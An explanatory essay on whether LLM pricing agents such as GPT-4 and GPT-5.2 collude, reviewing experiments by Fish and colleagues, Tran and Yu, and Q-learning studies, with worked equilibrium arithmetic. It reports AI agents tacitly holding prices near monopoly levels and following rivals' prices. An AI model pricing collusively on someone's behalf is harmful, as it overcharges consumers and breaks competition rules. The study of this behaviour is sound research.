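# Do AI agents trained on human text reproduce corporate strategies like collusion?

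## The question and the ways to test it

Economists call it algorithmic collusion when pricing software ends up charging more than competition would allow, without anyone having designed it to. Research began with simple learning programs, but since 2024 much of it has turned to language models, which are trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) names Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, among the firms already using such models for pricing.

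In their main experiment, two firms with the same costs sell similar products. Each firm has an agent set its prices. An agent is a program that chooses actions over many rounds on someone's behalf, and here it is the language model GPT-4. Before every round, each agent receives a prompt containing market data and written instructions, including one to "maximize the user's profit in the long run". The prompt does not mention cooperating with the other seller or retaliating against it, or say that the other seller is also software. The agents cannot exchange messages, yet both soon charge well above the competitive price.

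GPT-4 may price the way businesspeople do because it was trained on so much text about them. High prices alone cannot support this explanation, since at least three others would produce the same prices.

The answer depends partly on what "collusion" means. In explicit collusion, sellers agree in words on prices, quantities or who serves which customers. In tacit collusion, they keep prices high without any agreement because each expects the others to respond to a price cut. Tacit collusion worries regulators because competition law mostly targets agreements. The two agents above could not communicate in words, so they could only have colluded tacitly, and whether they did depends on how strictly one defines it. Fish and colleagues use a broad sense in which high prices are enough. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) does too, though it also notes the narrower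 sense, in which the firms' behaviour jointly sustains the prices. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, insist on the narrow sense and require punishment, meaning a response to a rival's price cut that makes the cut unprofitable. The narrow sense is more useful for asking where the conduct comes from, because high prices alone don't show whether two sellers each overcharge out of habit or deter each other from cutting prices.

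### What a language model has read

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in snippets from a very large body of mostly human text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Fish and colleagues say this stage aims to maximise people's expected satisfaction with the answers. OpenAI and Google used human feedback for GPT-4 and Gemini, while Anthropic used a written list of principles to help train Claude. The prompt, which is given when the model is used, does not change the trained model and only supplies the situation it responds to.

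Outsiders know only roughly what the pretraining text contains. About 60 per cent of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from the broader web, and the rest came from selected sources such as Wikipedia and books. For GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed little beyond "publicly available data" and licensed data. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to sort 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics and 24 formats. These categories are too broad to show how much of the web recommends following a price leader. The Industrial topic, for example, covers manufacturing, mining, agriculture and utilities together.

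Still, the training material certainly includes business text that describes one firm raising its price and its competitors following, cartels dividing up customers, and buyers squeezing suppliers. It also includes the rules against much of this conduct. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an open eight-terabyte training dataset, contains 6.7 million American court cases, along with government publications and regulatory documents. A judgment in a price-fixing case typically explains how the cartel worked before condemning it, so one document can contain both a method of collusion and the prohibition against it. Statutes and compliance manuals mainly describe what is prohibited.

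The claim that an AI agent copies people is incomplete unless it specifies which people and gives some reason why the prompt would lead the agent to copy them. Han, Huffman and Liu (2024), as described by Fish and colleagues, found that managers with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices up, while those with lower skills favoured undercutting and overestimated how much it would earn them. An agent could look collusive or start price wars, depending on which group it copied. It might equally copy a compliance officer, whose job includes preventing collusion. Post-training adds the influence of raters, whose approval shaped the model's answers and who may never have set a price.

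### One market, worked through

Whether high prices need any copying at all depends on what pays, and that takes some arithmetic. Fish and colleagues took their market from earlier work on learning programs by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), and several later experiments use it as well. Each of two sellers has a cost of 1 per unit. A customer buys from one seller, from the other, or not at all, and seller $i$'s share of the customers is

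$$q_i=\frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}},\qquad a=2,\; a_0=0,\; \mu=0.25.$$

Here $a$ is the appeal of either product and $a_0$ is the appeal of buying nothing. The smaller $\mu$ is, the more customers switch in response to a small price difference. Economists call this logit demand. A seller's profit in a round is $(p_i-1)q_i$, its margin times its share.

The competitive price is the one at which neither seller gains by changing its own price for one round. Suppose a seller raises its price a little. It earns more on the customers who stay, in proportion to $q_i$, and loses its margin on those who leave, whose number grows at the rate $q_i(1-q_i)/\mu$. Gain and loss balance when

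$$(p_i-1)(1-q_i)=\mu.$$

When both sellers charge the same price, this holds at 1.473. Each seller's term in the share formula is then $e^{0.527/0.25}\approx 8.23$, its share is $8.23/(8.23+8.23+1)=0.471$, and $0.473\times 0.529$ comes to 0.25 as required. Each earns 0.223 a round. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) gives an equation for the competitive price in the same kind of market, using the inverse of $\mu$ (4 in place of 0.25), and it also yields 1.473. The same equation gives a competitive price of exactly 1.50 if customers must buy from one of the two sellers.

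The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit. A single owner of both firms does not mind when a customer moves from one product to the other, and only loses those who stop buying altogether. So $1-q_i$ in the condition above gives way to $1-2q$, the share of customers who buy nothing:

$$(p-1)(1-2q)=\mu.$$

This holds at a price of 1.925. Each term is now $e^{0.3}\approx 1.35$, each firm's share is $1.35/3.70=0.365$, and 27 per cent of customers buy nothing. Each firm earns 0.337, one and a half times what it earns under competition.

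If one seller cheats for a single round while the other stays at 1.925, the cheat's best price again satisfies the first condition, with the rival's term fixed at 1.35. That price is about 1.66. The cheat takes 62 per cent of the customers and earns 0.412. Its rival keeps 22 per cent and earns less than it would have under plain competition.

| Situation | Own price | Rival's price | Own share | Own profit |
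|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the competitive price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.471 | 0.223 |
| Both at the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.365 | 0.337 |
| Undercutting a rival at the monopoly price | 1.66 | 1.925 | 0.622 | 0.412 |
| Being undercut | 1.925 | 1.66 | 0.217 | 0.201 |

The price index is a scale on which 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The undercut is at about 0.42.

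In a single round, cheating pays. Over many rounds it depends on patience, which economists express as a discount factor $\delta$: with $\delta=0.9$, a profit one round from now counts for nine tenths of the same profit today. Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price until one of them cuts, and then charge the competitive price for ever. Write $\pi^M$ for the monopoly profit, $\pi^D$ for the profit from the undercut and $\pi^N$ for the competitive profit. Holding the price is worth $\pi^M/(1-\delta)$, and cutting is worth $\pi^D+\delta\pi^N/(1-\delta)$. Holding is at least as good when

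$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{\pi^D-\pi^M}{\pi^D-\pi^N}=\frac{0.4117-0.3375}{0.4117-0.2229}\approx 0.39.$$

The threshold of 0.39 is low. Tran and Yu give their learning programs discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95 in this market. Prompts for language models often contain no number, only a phrase such as "in the long run", and almost any reading of that phrase implies a discount factor above 0.39.

So a seller that knew nothing about cartels could still have good reason to hold its price at 1.92, if it expected to be punished for cutting it. But two sellers that both charge 1.473 forever are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by changing its price alone, and many prices in between can be sustained too. Because the payoffs allow all of these prices, something else has to lead both sellers to expect the high one, and one candidate is the text they were both trained on.

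### Four explanations

Imitation means acting as people in the training text act in similar situations, whether or not doing so is profitable. An imitating agent would follow a rival's price rise because firms in its training text do. It would still follow if the payoffs were changed so that following lost money.

A fixed rule is a habit, such as a constant markup, that does not respond to the rival or the market. Tran and Yu trained a small language model by letting it price against copies of itself, and it settled on charging its cost plus half a unit, whatever the rival did. At a cost of 1, this gives a price of 1.50 and a price index of 0.06, which looks like healthy competition. They then multiplied every amount in the market by ten, which changed only the unit of account. The cost became 10 and the competitive price 14.73, but the rule gave a price of 10.50, and the index dropped to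 −0.94. A fixed rule with a larger markup would have looked like a cartel in the original units.

An agent may also simply be following its prompt, taking a request for profit, caution or an aggressive stance in its usual sense. This would help explain why Fish and colleagues could change prices with phrases that look innocuous.

Incentive reasoning is choosing an action because of its expected payoff, given how rivals will respond. The calculation above is an example, but an agent could also reason less precisely, for instance by noticing in the price history that its last price cut led to a bad month.

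The four explanations suggest different remedies. If agents imitate human text, one would change the training text or the prompt cues that lead them to imitate a particular kind of businessperson. If they follow a bad fixed rule, they need testing and retraining. If the conduct comes from the instruction, a better instruction should fix it. Incentive reasoning is harder to fix, because a capable reasoner may go on colluding for as long as it is profitable, so someone has to make it unprofitable through detection and penalties.

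The explanations overlap. Language models have been trained on game theory textbooks and lecture notes, and very likely on the papers about pricing programs. An agent that produces a punishment strategy may be reasoning, or it may be repeating what an economist wrote, which is also a way of imitating human text. Charging cost plus a markup is a habit, but it is also something shopkeepers do and write about. And when an agent is told to maximise long-run profit in a market where patience makes a high price sustainable, charging that price can both follow the instruction and respond to the incentive.

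It is more useful to ask what an agent's conduct depends on now than where its skills originally came from. Nearly everything a language model can do comes from text in some way, and tracing an output back to particular training documents is an unsolved problem, as Fish and colleagues point out. If an agent is imitating, its conduct depends on which situation from the text the prompt resembles. If it is following a fixed rule, its conduct depends on neither the rival nor the market. If it is obeying instructions, its conduct depends on the wording of the goal, and if it is reasoning about incentives, on the payoffs and the rival's likely response. An experimenter can vary each of these factors while holding the others roughly constant. An agent that learned game theory from a textbook counts as reasoning about incentives if it applies the theory correctly to new payoffs, and as imitating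 if it repeats the textbook's answer after the payoffs have changed.

### Five tests

| Test | Imitation predicts | A fixed rule predicts | Following the instruction predicts | Incentive reasoning predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a learner that has read nothing | The learner lacks the conduct | Nothing definite; the learner may form habits of its own | The learner lacks the conduct unless its reward calls for it | The learner finds the same conduct, given enough practice |
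| Force a price cut | The customary answer from the text, even where it does not pay | No answer | No definite answer, unless the prompt says how to treat rivals | An answer strong enough to make the cut unprofitable, if the future counts |
| Change the story but not the payoffs | Conduct changes with the story | The same numbers as before, so the price index moves if the currency does | No change while the goal keeps its wording | No change |
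| Change the training text | Conduct moves towards the new text | No change, unless the new text teaches another rule | No change, unless the model becomes more or less obedient | No change, unless the model reasons better or worse |
| Withdraw the incentive | Conduct persists | Conduct persists | Conduct persists while the instruction stands | Prices fall to the competitive level |

None of these tests is conclusive by itself. The usual learner with no training on human text is Q-learning, a program that keeps a table of how valuable each price is after each recent combination of prices and updates the table by trial and error. It can learn to collude in this market, but slowly. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) explains part of the reason. While the programs are still trying prices at random, price cuts go unpunished, and a collusive strategy cannot be the best reply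 to random pricing. Tran and Yu ran their Q-learners for 2.5 million rounds, compared with about 100 for most of their prompted pricing agents. Since Q-learning can reach high prices, they do not require human examples. But a language model that reaches them in a hundred rounds must be using something from its training, which could be the habits of businesspeople or the theories of economists.

In a forced price cut, the experimenter lowers one seller's price and watches how the other responds. An ordinary competitor also follows a cut. In the worked example, if a rival drops from 1.925 to 1.473, the best price for the current round drops from 1.66 to 1.473, which is about 0.42 of the rival's cut. Only a response clearly larger than that points to punishment. The agents' notes are not a reliable substitute for this experiment, because most of the agents that wrote about price wars in Tran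 and Yu's pricing runs never started one.

Changing the story in the prompt tests imitation most directly, and even ordinary prompts contain a lot of story that is easy to overlook. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a simulated auction whose prompts named a fictitious exchange for "highly illiquid or unique assets" and quoted a data delay of 20 milliseconds. The post attributes the agents' behaviour to the mechanics of the simulation and treats the jargon as framing. Running the same auction without the jargon would test that explanation.

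Changing a model's training text is the hardest of the five methods, because outsiders cannot repeat the pretraining of a commercial model. They can train small models from scratch, as Wettig and colleagues did when they changed the mix of topics and formats and raised average scores on nine standard tests from 51.6 to 54.6 per cent. They can also train a finished model further, as *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) does before putting the retrained agents into the two-seller market. Such results need careful reading, because new text can change a model's habitual behaviour, its arithmetic and how closely it follows instructions all at once, and the price reflects the combined effect.

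Experimenters often withdraw the incentive by rewriting the goal so that only the current round counts. Tran and Yu did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had been matching every price cut in full. Under the new goal it matched only 0.40 of a cut, about what an ordinary competitor would do, even though the notes in front of it still called for matching cuts. The model may have been reasoning about incentives, but obedience to the changed instruction explains the result nearly as well. Limiting the market to a single round, or hiding each seller's past prices from the other, would remove the incentive without changing the goal.

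The distinction matters in practice because instructions and incentives can lead to different behaviour. When *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) added a prompt against collusion, two patient agents lowered their average price to 1.04, 29 per cent below the competitive price of 1.47. Sellers that had only lost their reason to collude would have stopped at the competitive price, so these agents seem to have obeyed the prompt and overdone it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), however, describes a study in which a written ban did not reduce collusion but an enforcement mechanism did.

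## Two GPT-4 sellers that kept prices high without being told to

Fish and colleagues released their experiment in January 2024 and have kept adding to it, most recently in August 2026. The main runs date from December 2023 and January 2024 and use a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI has since replaced several times. They still matter because later experiments borrow their design and because the team repeated part of the experiment on GPT-5.2 in February 2026.

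### What the agents saw

The market is the same as in the worked example, except that the experimenters multiplied quantities, and therefore profits, by 100. They thought "80.4 units sold" would be more natural input for a language model than "0.804 units sold".

A run lasts 300 rounds. In each round both agents set a price, and each then learns both prices but only its own sales and profit. The prompt lists these figures for the last 100 rounds. It also gives the unit cost and states that no customer would pay more than a certain amount, which the experimenters set at 2.34 times the monopoly price to discourage absurd prices. The prompt omits the demand formula, so an agent can find the best price only by trying different ones.

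A language model keeps no memory between calls, so each agent has two text files, one for plans and one for insights, which it rewrites every round and receives in its next prompt. In a test with a single seller, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in 12 of 12 runs, but in only 6 of 12 when the experimenters wiped both files between rounds. The team chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that could do this task. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, in one case because its advice might "take advantage of consumers".

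A language model might well treat $2 and $20 differently even when costs and customers' budgets also grow tenfold, so the experiment varied the scale of all dollar amounts. A third of the runs used the original amounts, a third multiplied them by 3.2, and a third multiplied them by 10. The results below are all converted back to the original scale.

### Two prompts and two price levels

Both prompts make long-run profit the top priority and tell the agent to explore many pricing strategies. They differ in their closing lines, where one repeats the profit goal and adds that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability".

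This is the profit prompt. The undercutting prompt instead allows "possibly risky or aggressive options for data-gathering purposes", says that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold", and advises against settling on a strategy too early. The experimenters ran each prompt 21 times, giving both sellers the same one, and averaged prices and profits over the last 50 rounds.

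Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The average price with the undercutting prompt was 1.689, a price index of 0.48. The profit prompt led to much higher prices, in some runs higher than a monopolist would charge, and to profits close to the monopoly level.

| Model and prompt | Average price | Price index | Average profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.473 | 0 | 22.29 |
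| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.689 | 0.48 | 28.62 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt with discounting | 1.685 | 0.47 | 28.25 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 0.70 | 27.19 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.925 | 1 | 33.75 |

A sample log that Fish and colleagues print, from a run with slightly different wording, illustrates how two sellers can reach high prices. In round 1 one agent charged 1.50 and the other 3.75. By round 6 they were at 2.15 and 2.00, and in rounds 8 and 9 they charged identical prices, first 1.85 and then 1.80. At 1.80 each earned 32.66, nearly the monopoly profit, yet one agent planned at that point to price 25 to 50 cents below its competitor. Neither seller in this log had punished the other. They had started far apart and come down from high prices to a profitable level, so a high price after a few rounds doesn't require an elaborate strategy.

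Only the undercutting prompt tells the agent that a lower price sells more. Earlier work on Q-learning found that giving the programs this fact can change prices a good deal, but GPT-4 already had this information. When the experimenters asked fresh agents with no market history whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20. The undercutting prompt therefore only added emphasis, which was apparently enough to change the price.

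It is harder to tell which phrase caused the effect, because the prompts differ in four ways at once: the warning about profitability, the permission to take risks, the remark about undercutting and the advice on when to settle.

### What the agents wrote about price wars

The plans file may help explain the prices. The experimenters split all the plans from the 42 runs into 88,419 sentences, almost evenly divided between the two prompts, and found 239 that contained "price war" or "pricing war". To sort these by meaning, they used an OpenAI model that turns each sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for sentences that have similar meanings. They then checked whether each sentence was closer to phrases like "avoid a price war" or "start a price war". Of the 239, 221 were closer to avoiding one, and about 60 per cent of those came from runs with the profit prompt.

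This is only a correlation, and it rests on few sentences, since about one in 370 mentions a price war. More generally, a language model's account of itself can be wrong. GPT-4 answered no when asked in October 2024 whether it would lead a merchant into collusion.

So Fish and colleagues devised a test they call implantation. Because the market was simulated, they could rewind each run to the start of a given round, replace an agent's plans with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, empty its insights file and let it set its price again. One of the sentences begins "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war". They tested three such sentences on both agents in each of 42 runs, at each of twelve rounds (2 to 13), which gave 3,024 new prices to compare with the originals. On average the new prices were 0.039 higher, or about 0.09 on the price index.

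Emptying the insights file is a flaw in this comparison, because the agent lost its earlier lessons when it received the new plan. A second test largely fixes this. The experimenters reused the same rounds and emptied the insights file again, but implanted one of four sentences recommending undercutting. Prices fell by 0.038 over 4,032 observations. The missing insights cannot explain both a rise and a fall, so the wording of the plan must have affected the price.

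These results show that the plans influence the agents' pricing. But an agent that follows whatever its notes recommend would pass both tests, regardless of the reasoning in the notes. The implantation also measures only a single price in the opening rounds of a run, and prices 250 rounds later might depend on other things. Nor does the finding explain why GPT-4 wrote about avoiding price wars in the first place, which Fish and colleagues call an open question.

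They have an answer to the worry that so few sentences mention price wars. The implanted warning raised prices by 0.058 in runs with the undercutting prompt but by only 0.020 in runs with the profit prompt. They infer that agents with the profit prompt were already disposed to avoid price wars, even when their plans did not mention them. That may be right, but those agents also tended to charge more to begin with, and a seller already near the most profitable price has less reason to raise it.

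Sorting all 88,419 sentences into 20 groups by meaning gives broader support. Sentences from plans written under the undercutting prompt are most over-represented in a group about continuing to undercut the competitor, and those from plans written under the profit prompt in a group about keeping the price within a range that has been profitable. The agents' notes are therefore consistent with their prices even where the notes don't mention a price war.

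### How strongly sellers followed each other's prices

If high prices rest on punishment, a seller should respond when its rival charges less. Fish and colleagues looked for this in the prices from round 101 onwards with a regression, which estimates how far a seller's price moves with its own last price and its rival's:

$$p_t = k+\lambda\,p_{t-1}+\theta\,r_{t-1}+\text{error}.$$

Here $p$ is the seller's price, $r$ is the rival's, and $k$ is a constant for each seller in each run. With the profit prompt, $\lambda$ was 0.484 and $\theta$ was 0.103. With the undercutting prompt, $\lambda$ was 0.280 and $\theta$ was 0.022, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Sellers with the profit prompt therefore followed their rivals more closely and for longer. The paper describes this pattern as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments.

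These numbers are small, which is a reason not to make much of that. Suppose a rival cuts its price by 10 cents and keeps it there. Under the profit prompt, the seller first lowers its own price by about 1 cent. Because each price partly carries over into the next, its response builds up to $\theta/(1-\lambda)=0.103/0.516\approx 0.20$ of the cut, or 2 cents. An ordinary competitor would come down by roughly 4 cents. On these estimates, the sellers responded slowly and weakly to price cuts, and a rival could have undercut them at little risk.

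The regression may understate how strongly the sellers would respond in a real price war. It uses whatever price changes happened to occur, and many of these may have been small experiments that a rival had no reason to answer. It may also overstate the response if both prices drifted in the same direction for separate reasons. Only a deliberate price cut can distinguish between these cases, so Tran and Yu later reran the design with forced cuts.

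### Noise, unequal sellers and a newer model

Prices stayed high under most of the changes the experimenters made. In one set of runs, demand varied randomly from round to round, and the prompt warned the agents about this. Prices stayed above the competitive level, and the profit prompt again led to higher prices. In another set, one seller had a better product. It charged and earned more than its rival, but both still overcharged. In an April 2025 talk, Fish and colleagues reported that high prices also occurred when a language model competed against a Q-learning program.

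When the two sellers had different prompts, both charged above the competitive price, but the agent with the profit prompt charged more, and its rival earned more by undercutting it. The agent with the profit prompt also charged less than it did against a copy of itself. So its price depended in some way on its rival, even if the regression suggests that it responded only weakly from one round to the next.

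Human subjects in laboratory markets collude less when experimenters make them discount later profits. To test whether the agents would too, the team rewrote the undercutting prompt to say that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price over 12 runs was 1.685, almost the same as before, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars as under the original undercutting prompt. The team speculates that mentioning the future, even to play it down, drew more attention to it.

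This doesn't show that the agents ignored incentives, because a careful reasoner could have read the new prompt and changed nothing. A general preference for earlier profit hardly implies a discount factor below the threshold of 0.39.

The most recent evidence comes from GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Fish and colleagues ran it 21 times with the profit prompt and high reasoning effort. Although much more capable than GPT-4, it still charged more than the competitive price, with an average of 1.79 and a median of 1.72. Its average profit was 27.19, a little under halfway from the competitive to the monopoly level, whereas GPT-4 had come close to the monopoly level with the same prompt.

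If both sellers always charged the average price of 1.79, each would earn about 32.5. The actual average profit was lower, so prices must have varied a lot, either between the two sellers in a run or from one run to another. A few runs with very high prices and few customers would produce this pattern, since they would raise the average price and lower the average profit. The median profit of 29.19 is consistent with this explanation. "Halfway to monopoly" is therefore a fair summary of the runs as a whole, but it may describe few individual runs.

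### Auctions and divided markets

The team also tested the agents as buyers. Two bidders repeatedly compete for an item worth the same to both, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. In the one-round game, the bidders push the price up to the item's full value and earn nothing.

The two auction prompts are identical except for one clause. One prompt includes a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments and so higher profits when the agent wins, and the other includes a reminder that higher bids are more likely to win. Both statements are true in any such auction. Over 12 runs with each prompt, bidders reminded of payments each earned an average of 11.5 per cent of the item's value per round, while those reminded of winning each earned 0.6 per cent. Since the two bidders' profits add up to the item's value minus the winning bid, the average winning bid was about 77 per cent of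 the value in the first case and 99 per cent in the second. This is better evidence for the effect of emphasis than the pricing prompts provide, because only one clause could have caused the difference.

In all these experiments the agents compete over a single price or bid, so they can avoid competition only by holding back on it. Sellers with several products can also divide the products between them. Each can then charge a monopoly price for its own products, and neither needs to watch the other's prices closely, because a seller can detect a breach by seeing its rival sell in its market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) studies this conduct, known as market division, among language-model agents competing in several commodities.

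Market division does not by itself suggest that the models copied business practice either. Fish and colleagues cite work by Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) in which Q-learning programs, which are not trained on text, divided the items in an auction between themselves. To show that language models divide markets because companies do, researchers would have to find them doing it where it is unprofitable.

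### What the four explanations make of the results

We can fairly safely rule out that the agents followed a fixed rule in dollars. Among the plans written under the profit prompt, one recommends a price of $2.00 to $2.10, another $6.30 to $6.35 and a third $20 to $21, but these come from three different currency scales and are nearly the same price on the original one. A percentage rule is harder to rule out. Changing the currency kept the cost in the same proportion to what customers would pay, so charging twice the cost would always give 2.00 on the original scale. But other runs with the same prompt settled at 1.72 to 1.79 or at 2.24 to 2.30, so the agents did not all share one markup, and in the runs with unequal sellers, the one with the better product charged more at the same cost. A looser habit of finding a profitable price and staying near it fits the plans better. Running the agents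 with different costs would be an easy way to check this, and a sensible test for any firm about to deploy one.

The evidence best supports the explanation that the agents were following their instructions. Prices and bids changed with the wording while the payoffs stayed the same, and the auction traces the effect to a single clause. This suggests that better instructions would help, but only up to a point. A prompt that all but recommended undercutting still left prices almost halfway to the monopoly level, and asking the agents to value early profits more had no effect. A merchant also can't easily tell which innocent phrase will raise prices, and would have had no reason to suspect the profit prompt.

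The warnings about price wars suggest that the agents reasoned about incentives, as does the finding that agents with the profit prompt charged less against a rival that charged less. Their weak response to the rival's last price is evidence against this, because it would not have deterred a rival from undercutting them. The experiment never removed the incentive to keep prices high, for instance by limiting the market to one round, so it cannot show whether prices would have fallen without it. It also cannot show whether penalties would work.

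The best sign of imitation is that the agents wrote about reducing production costs, even though the cost was a fixed number in the prompt. Sentences on this subject form one of the groups most typical of the profit prompt. In round 286 of one run, the agent planned to "coordinate with the production team" to see whether the unit cost could come down, but there was no production team. The agent was writing what a business plan usually contains, whether or not it applied. Its warnings about unhealthy price wars may have the same origin. If so, the two prompts may simply have led the agents to imitate different kinds of manager.

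But a model can copy the language of business plans without copying prices from them. Fish and colleagues raise the possibility that models learn collusive pricing from published antitrust cases and from papers like their own. If so, every new prosecution would give models more to learn from. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it varied the instructions and the notes but not the business setting or the model's training text. It therefore gives no grounds yet for filtering that text.

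## Pricing programs that have read no text

Q-learning programs, which are not trained on text, offer a comparison with GPT-4. A Q-learner starts with a list of prices it may charge and no information about costs, demand or cartels. It then observes only its own profit and the prices both sellers charged.

### How Q-learning works

A Q-learner's table has a row for each situation, usually the pair of prices from the previous round, and a column for each price. The entry $Q(s,p)$ estimates the total discounted profit from charging $p$ in situation $s$ and then charging whichever price has the highest entry in every later round. Suppose the program charges $p$, earns a profit of $\pi$ and arrives in situation $s'$. It then changes that one entry and leaves the rest of the table alone:

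$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,p)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,p)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{p'}Q_{\text{old}}(s',p')\right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the new experience replaces the old estimate, and $\delta$ is the discount factor.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, provide convenient numbers for an example. They reduce the market from the worked example to two prices, the competitive 1.473 and the monopoly 1.925, and set $\delta=0.95$ and $\alpha=0.15$. The starting entries assume that the rival picks its price at random. The high price then earns 0.3375 or 0.118, depending on the rival, which averages 0.228 a round and is worth 4.555 in total. The low price earns 0.368 or 0.223 and is worth 5.908. Now suppose both sellers charge the high price for two rounds running. The entry for repeating the high price becomes

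$$0.85\times4.555+0.15\times(0.3375+0.95\times5.908)=4.764.$$

This is still well below 5.908, so the low price still has the higher entry in the table. The entry would have risen to 4.731 even if the rival had charged the low price, because most of the update comes from the estimated future profit and little from the profit just earned. A single round therefore provides little information about whether the high price pays, and the program has to update the same entry many times.

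The program also has to try prices that look bad, so experimenters usually make it pick its price at random with a probability that starts at 1 and gradually falls towards zero.

### High prices and punishment by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two Q-learners with a discount factor of 0.95 into the market from the worked example. The programs could choose among 15 prices, from 1.43, just below the competitive price, to 1.97, just above the monopoly price. Each program remembered one round of prices, so its table covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries. The researchers ran each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed 1,000 times. They counted a run as finished once neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds.

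The programs took between about 400,000 and several million rounds to learn, mostly because they explore by picking prices at random. In the setting the paper examines most closely, a program still picks two-thirds of its prices at random after 100,000 rounds.

Prices ended up above the competitive level in almost every run but rarely reached the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues measure profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 100 per cent is the monopoly profit. The programs averaged 70 to 90 per cent, depending on the settings.

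| Situation | Average profit on this scale |
|---|---|
| Two sellers, discount factor 0.95 | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers, discount factor 0.35 | 16% |
| Two trained sellers, each facing a new rival | about 20% at first |

Setting the discount factor to 0.35 tests what happens without the incentive to hold the monopoly price, since the worked example put the threshold for holding it at about 0.39. Profits above the competitive level almost vanished, and up to 12 of the remaining 16 points could come from the list of prices, which did not include the exact competitive price. Programs without memory, which cannot respond to a price cut, also priced close to the competitive level. A fixed habit of charging high prices would have survived both changes. However, profits rose slightly again at even lower discount factors, which fits the incentive explanation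 less well. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a low discount factor makes the program overwrite its old estimates too quickly.

Once a pair of programs had settled on a price, the experimenters made one undercut the other for a single round and let the other respond. In pairs that had settled at 1.78, which are typical, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next round, whatever the size of the cut. For a 4-cent cut, that drop is about six times the cut, whereas an ordinary competitor would match less than half of it. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The cut reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and more than 95 per cent of cuts lost money.

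### Collusion or unfinished learning

Economists disagree about whether such programs collude or merely fail to learn properly. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) gave good reason to doubt collusion by testing programs that either had no memory or counted only the current round's profit, so punishment could not have kept prices high. Prices still settled far above cost, even though each program could have earned more by undercutting the other. Part of the reason is that a Q-learner updates only its estimate for the price it charged, so it may not retry a price that did badly early on. Asker and colleagues also tested programs that could work out what every other price would have earned in the same round, and these programs set more competitive prices.

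In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) studied programs that operate batteries and similarly suggest that apparent collusion could come from poor exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. Lambin goes further in a conference talk, arguing that the high prices come from programs learning at the same time and that the apparent punishments are spurious too.

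Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?*, replied by comparing two ways of exploring in the market that Asker and colleagues had used, with identical products, a cost of 1 and customers who pay at most 2. Asker and colleagues had set every starting entry far too high. Each price a program tries then does worse than its entry predicted, so the program moves on to another, until the entries have fallen to realistic values and the experimenting stops. Memoryless programs that explored this way ended up with high prices, but those that started with neutral entries and explored at random went down to about 1.07, the lowest price above cost on their list. When the random explorers had memory and put enough weight on future profits, they earned over 80 per cent of monopoly profits and punished price cuts that the researchers forced on a rival.

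High prices reflect collusion in some programs and a failure to learn in others. Which explanation applies can depend on the values a programmer entered in a table before the first round, and the firm's managers may never hear about those values.

The reply doesn't settle the objections by den Boer and colleagues, who criticise the 2020 experiment itself. They allowed only two prices, which gives each seller 16 possible strategies, so they could list every equilibrium. In 41 per cent of their 1,000 runs, the programs reached a collusive equilibrium in which a price cut leads to one round of low prices and then a return to high ones. In another 2.4 per cent, any cut would have ended the high prices for good, and in 3.6 per cent both sellers always charged the low price. The remaining runs, about 53 per cent, ended in no equilibrium. Yet both sellers were charging the high price about 75 per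 cent of the time, so much of the high pricing occurred without a collusive equilibrium.

They also show that forcing a seller to cut its price can give a misleading result. Suppose sellers A and B both charge the high price except in the round after A undercuts B, when both charge the low price. If an experimenter forces A to cut, the response looks like punishment, and the cut loses A money at any discount factor above 0.27. But B could undercut A in every round and A would never respond. Forcing each seller in turn to cut would reveal this. Such pairs can't have been common in the 2020 experiment, because the seller that could undercut without being punished would have made about half of their forced cuts, and nearly all the forced cuts in the experiment lost money.

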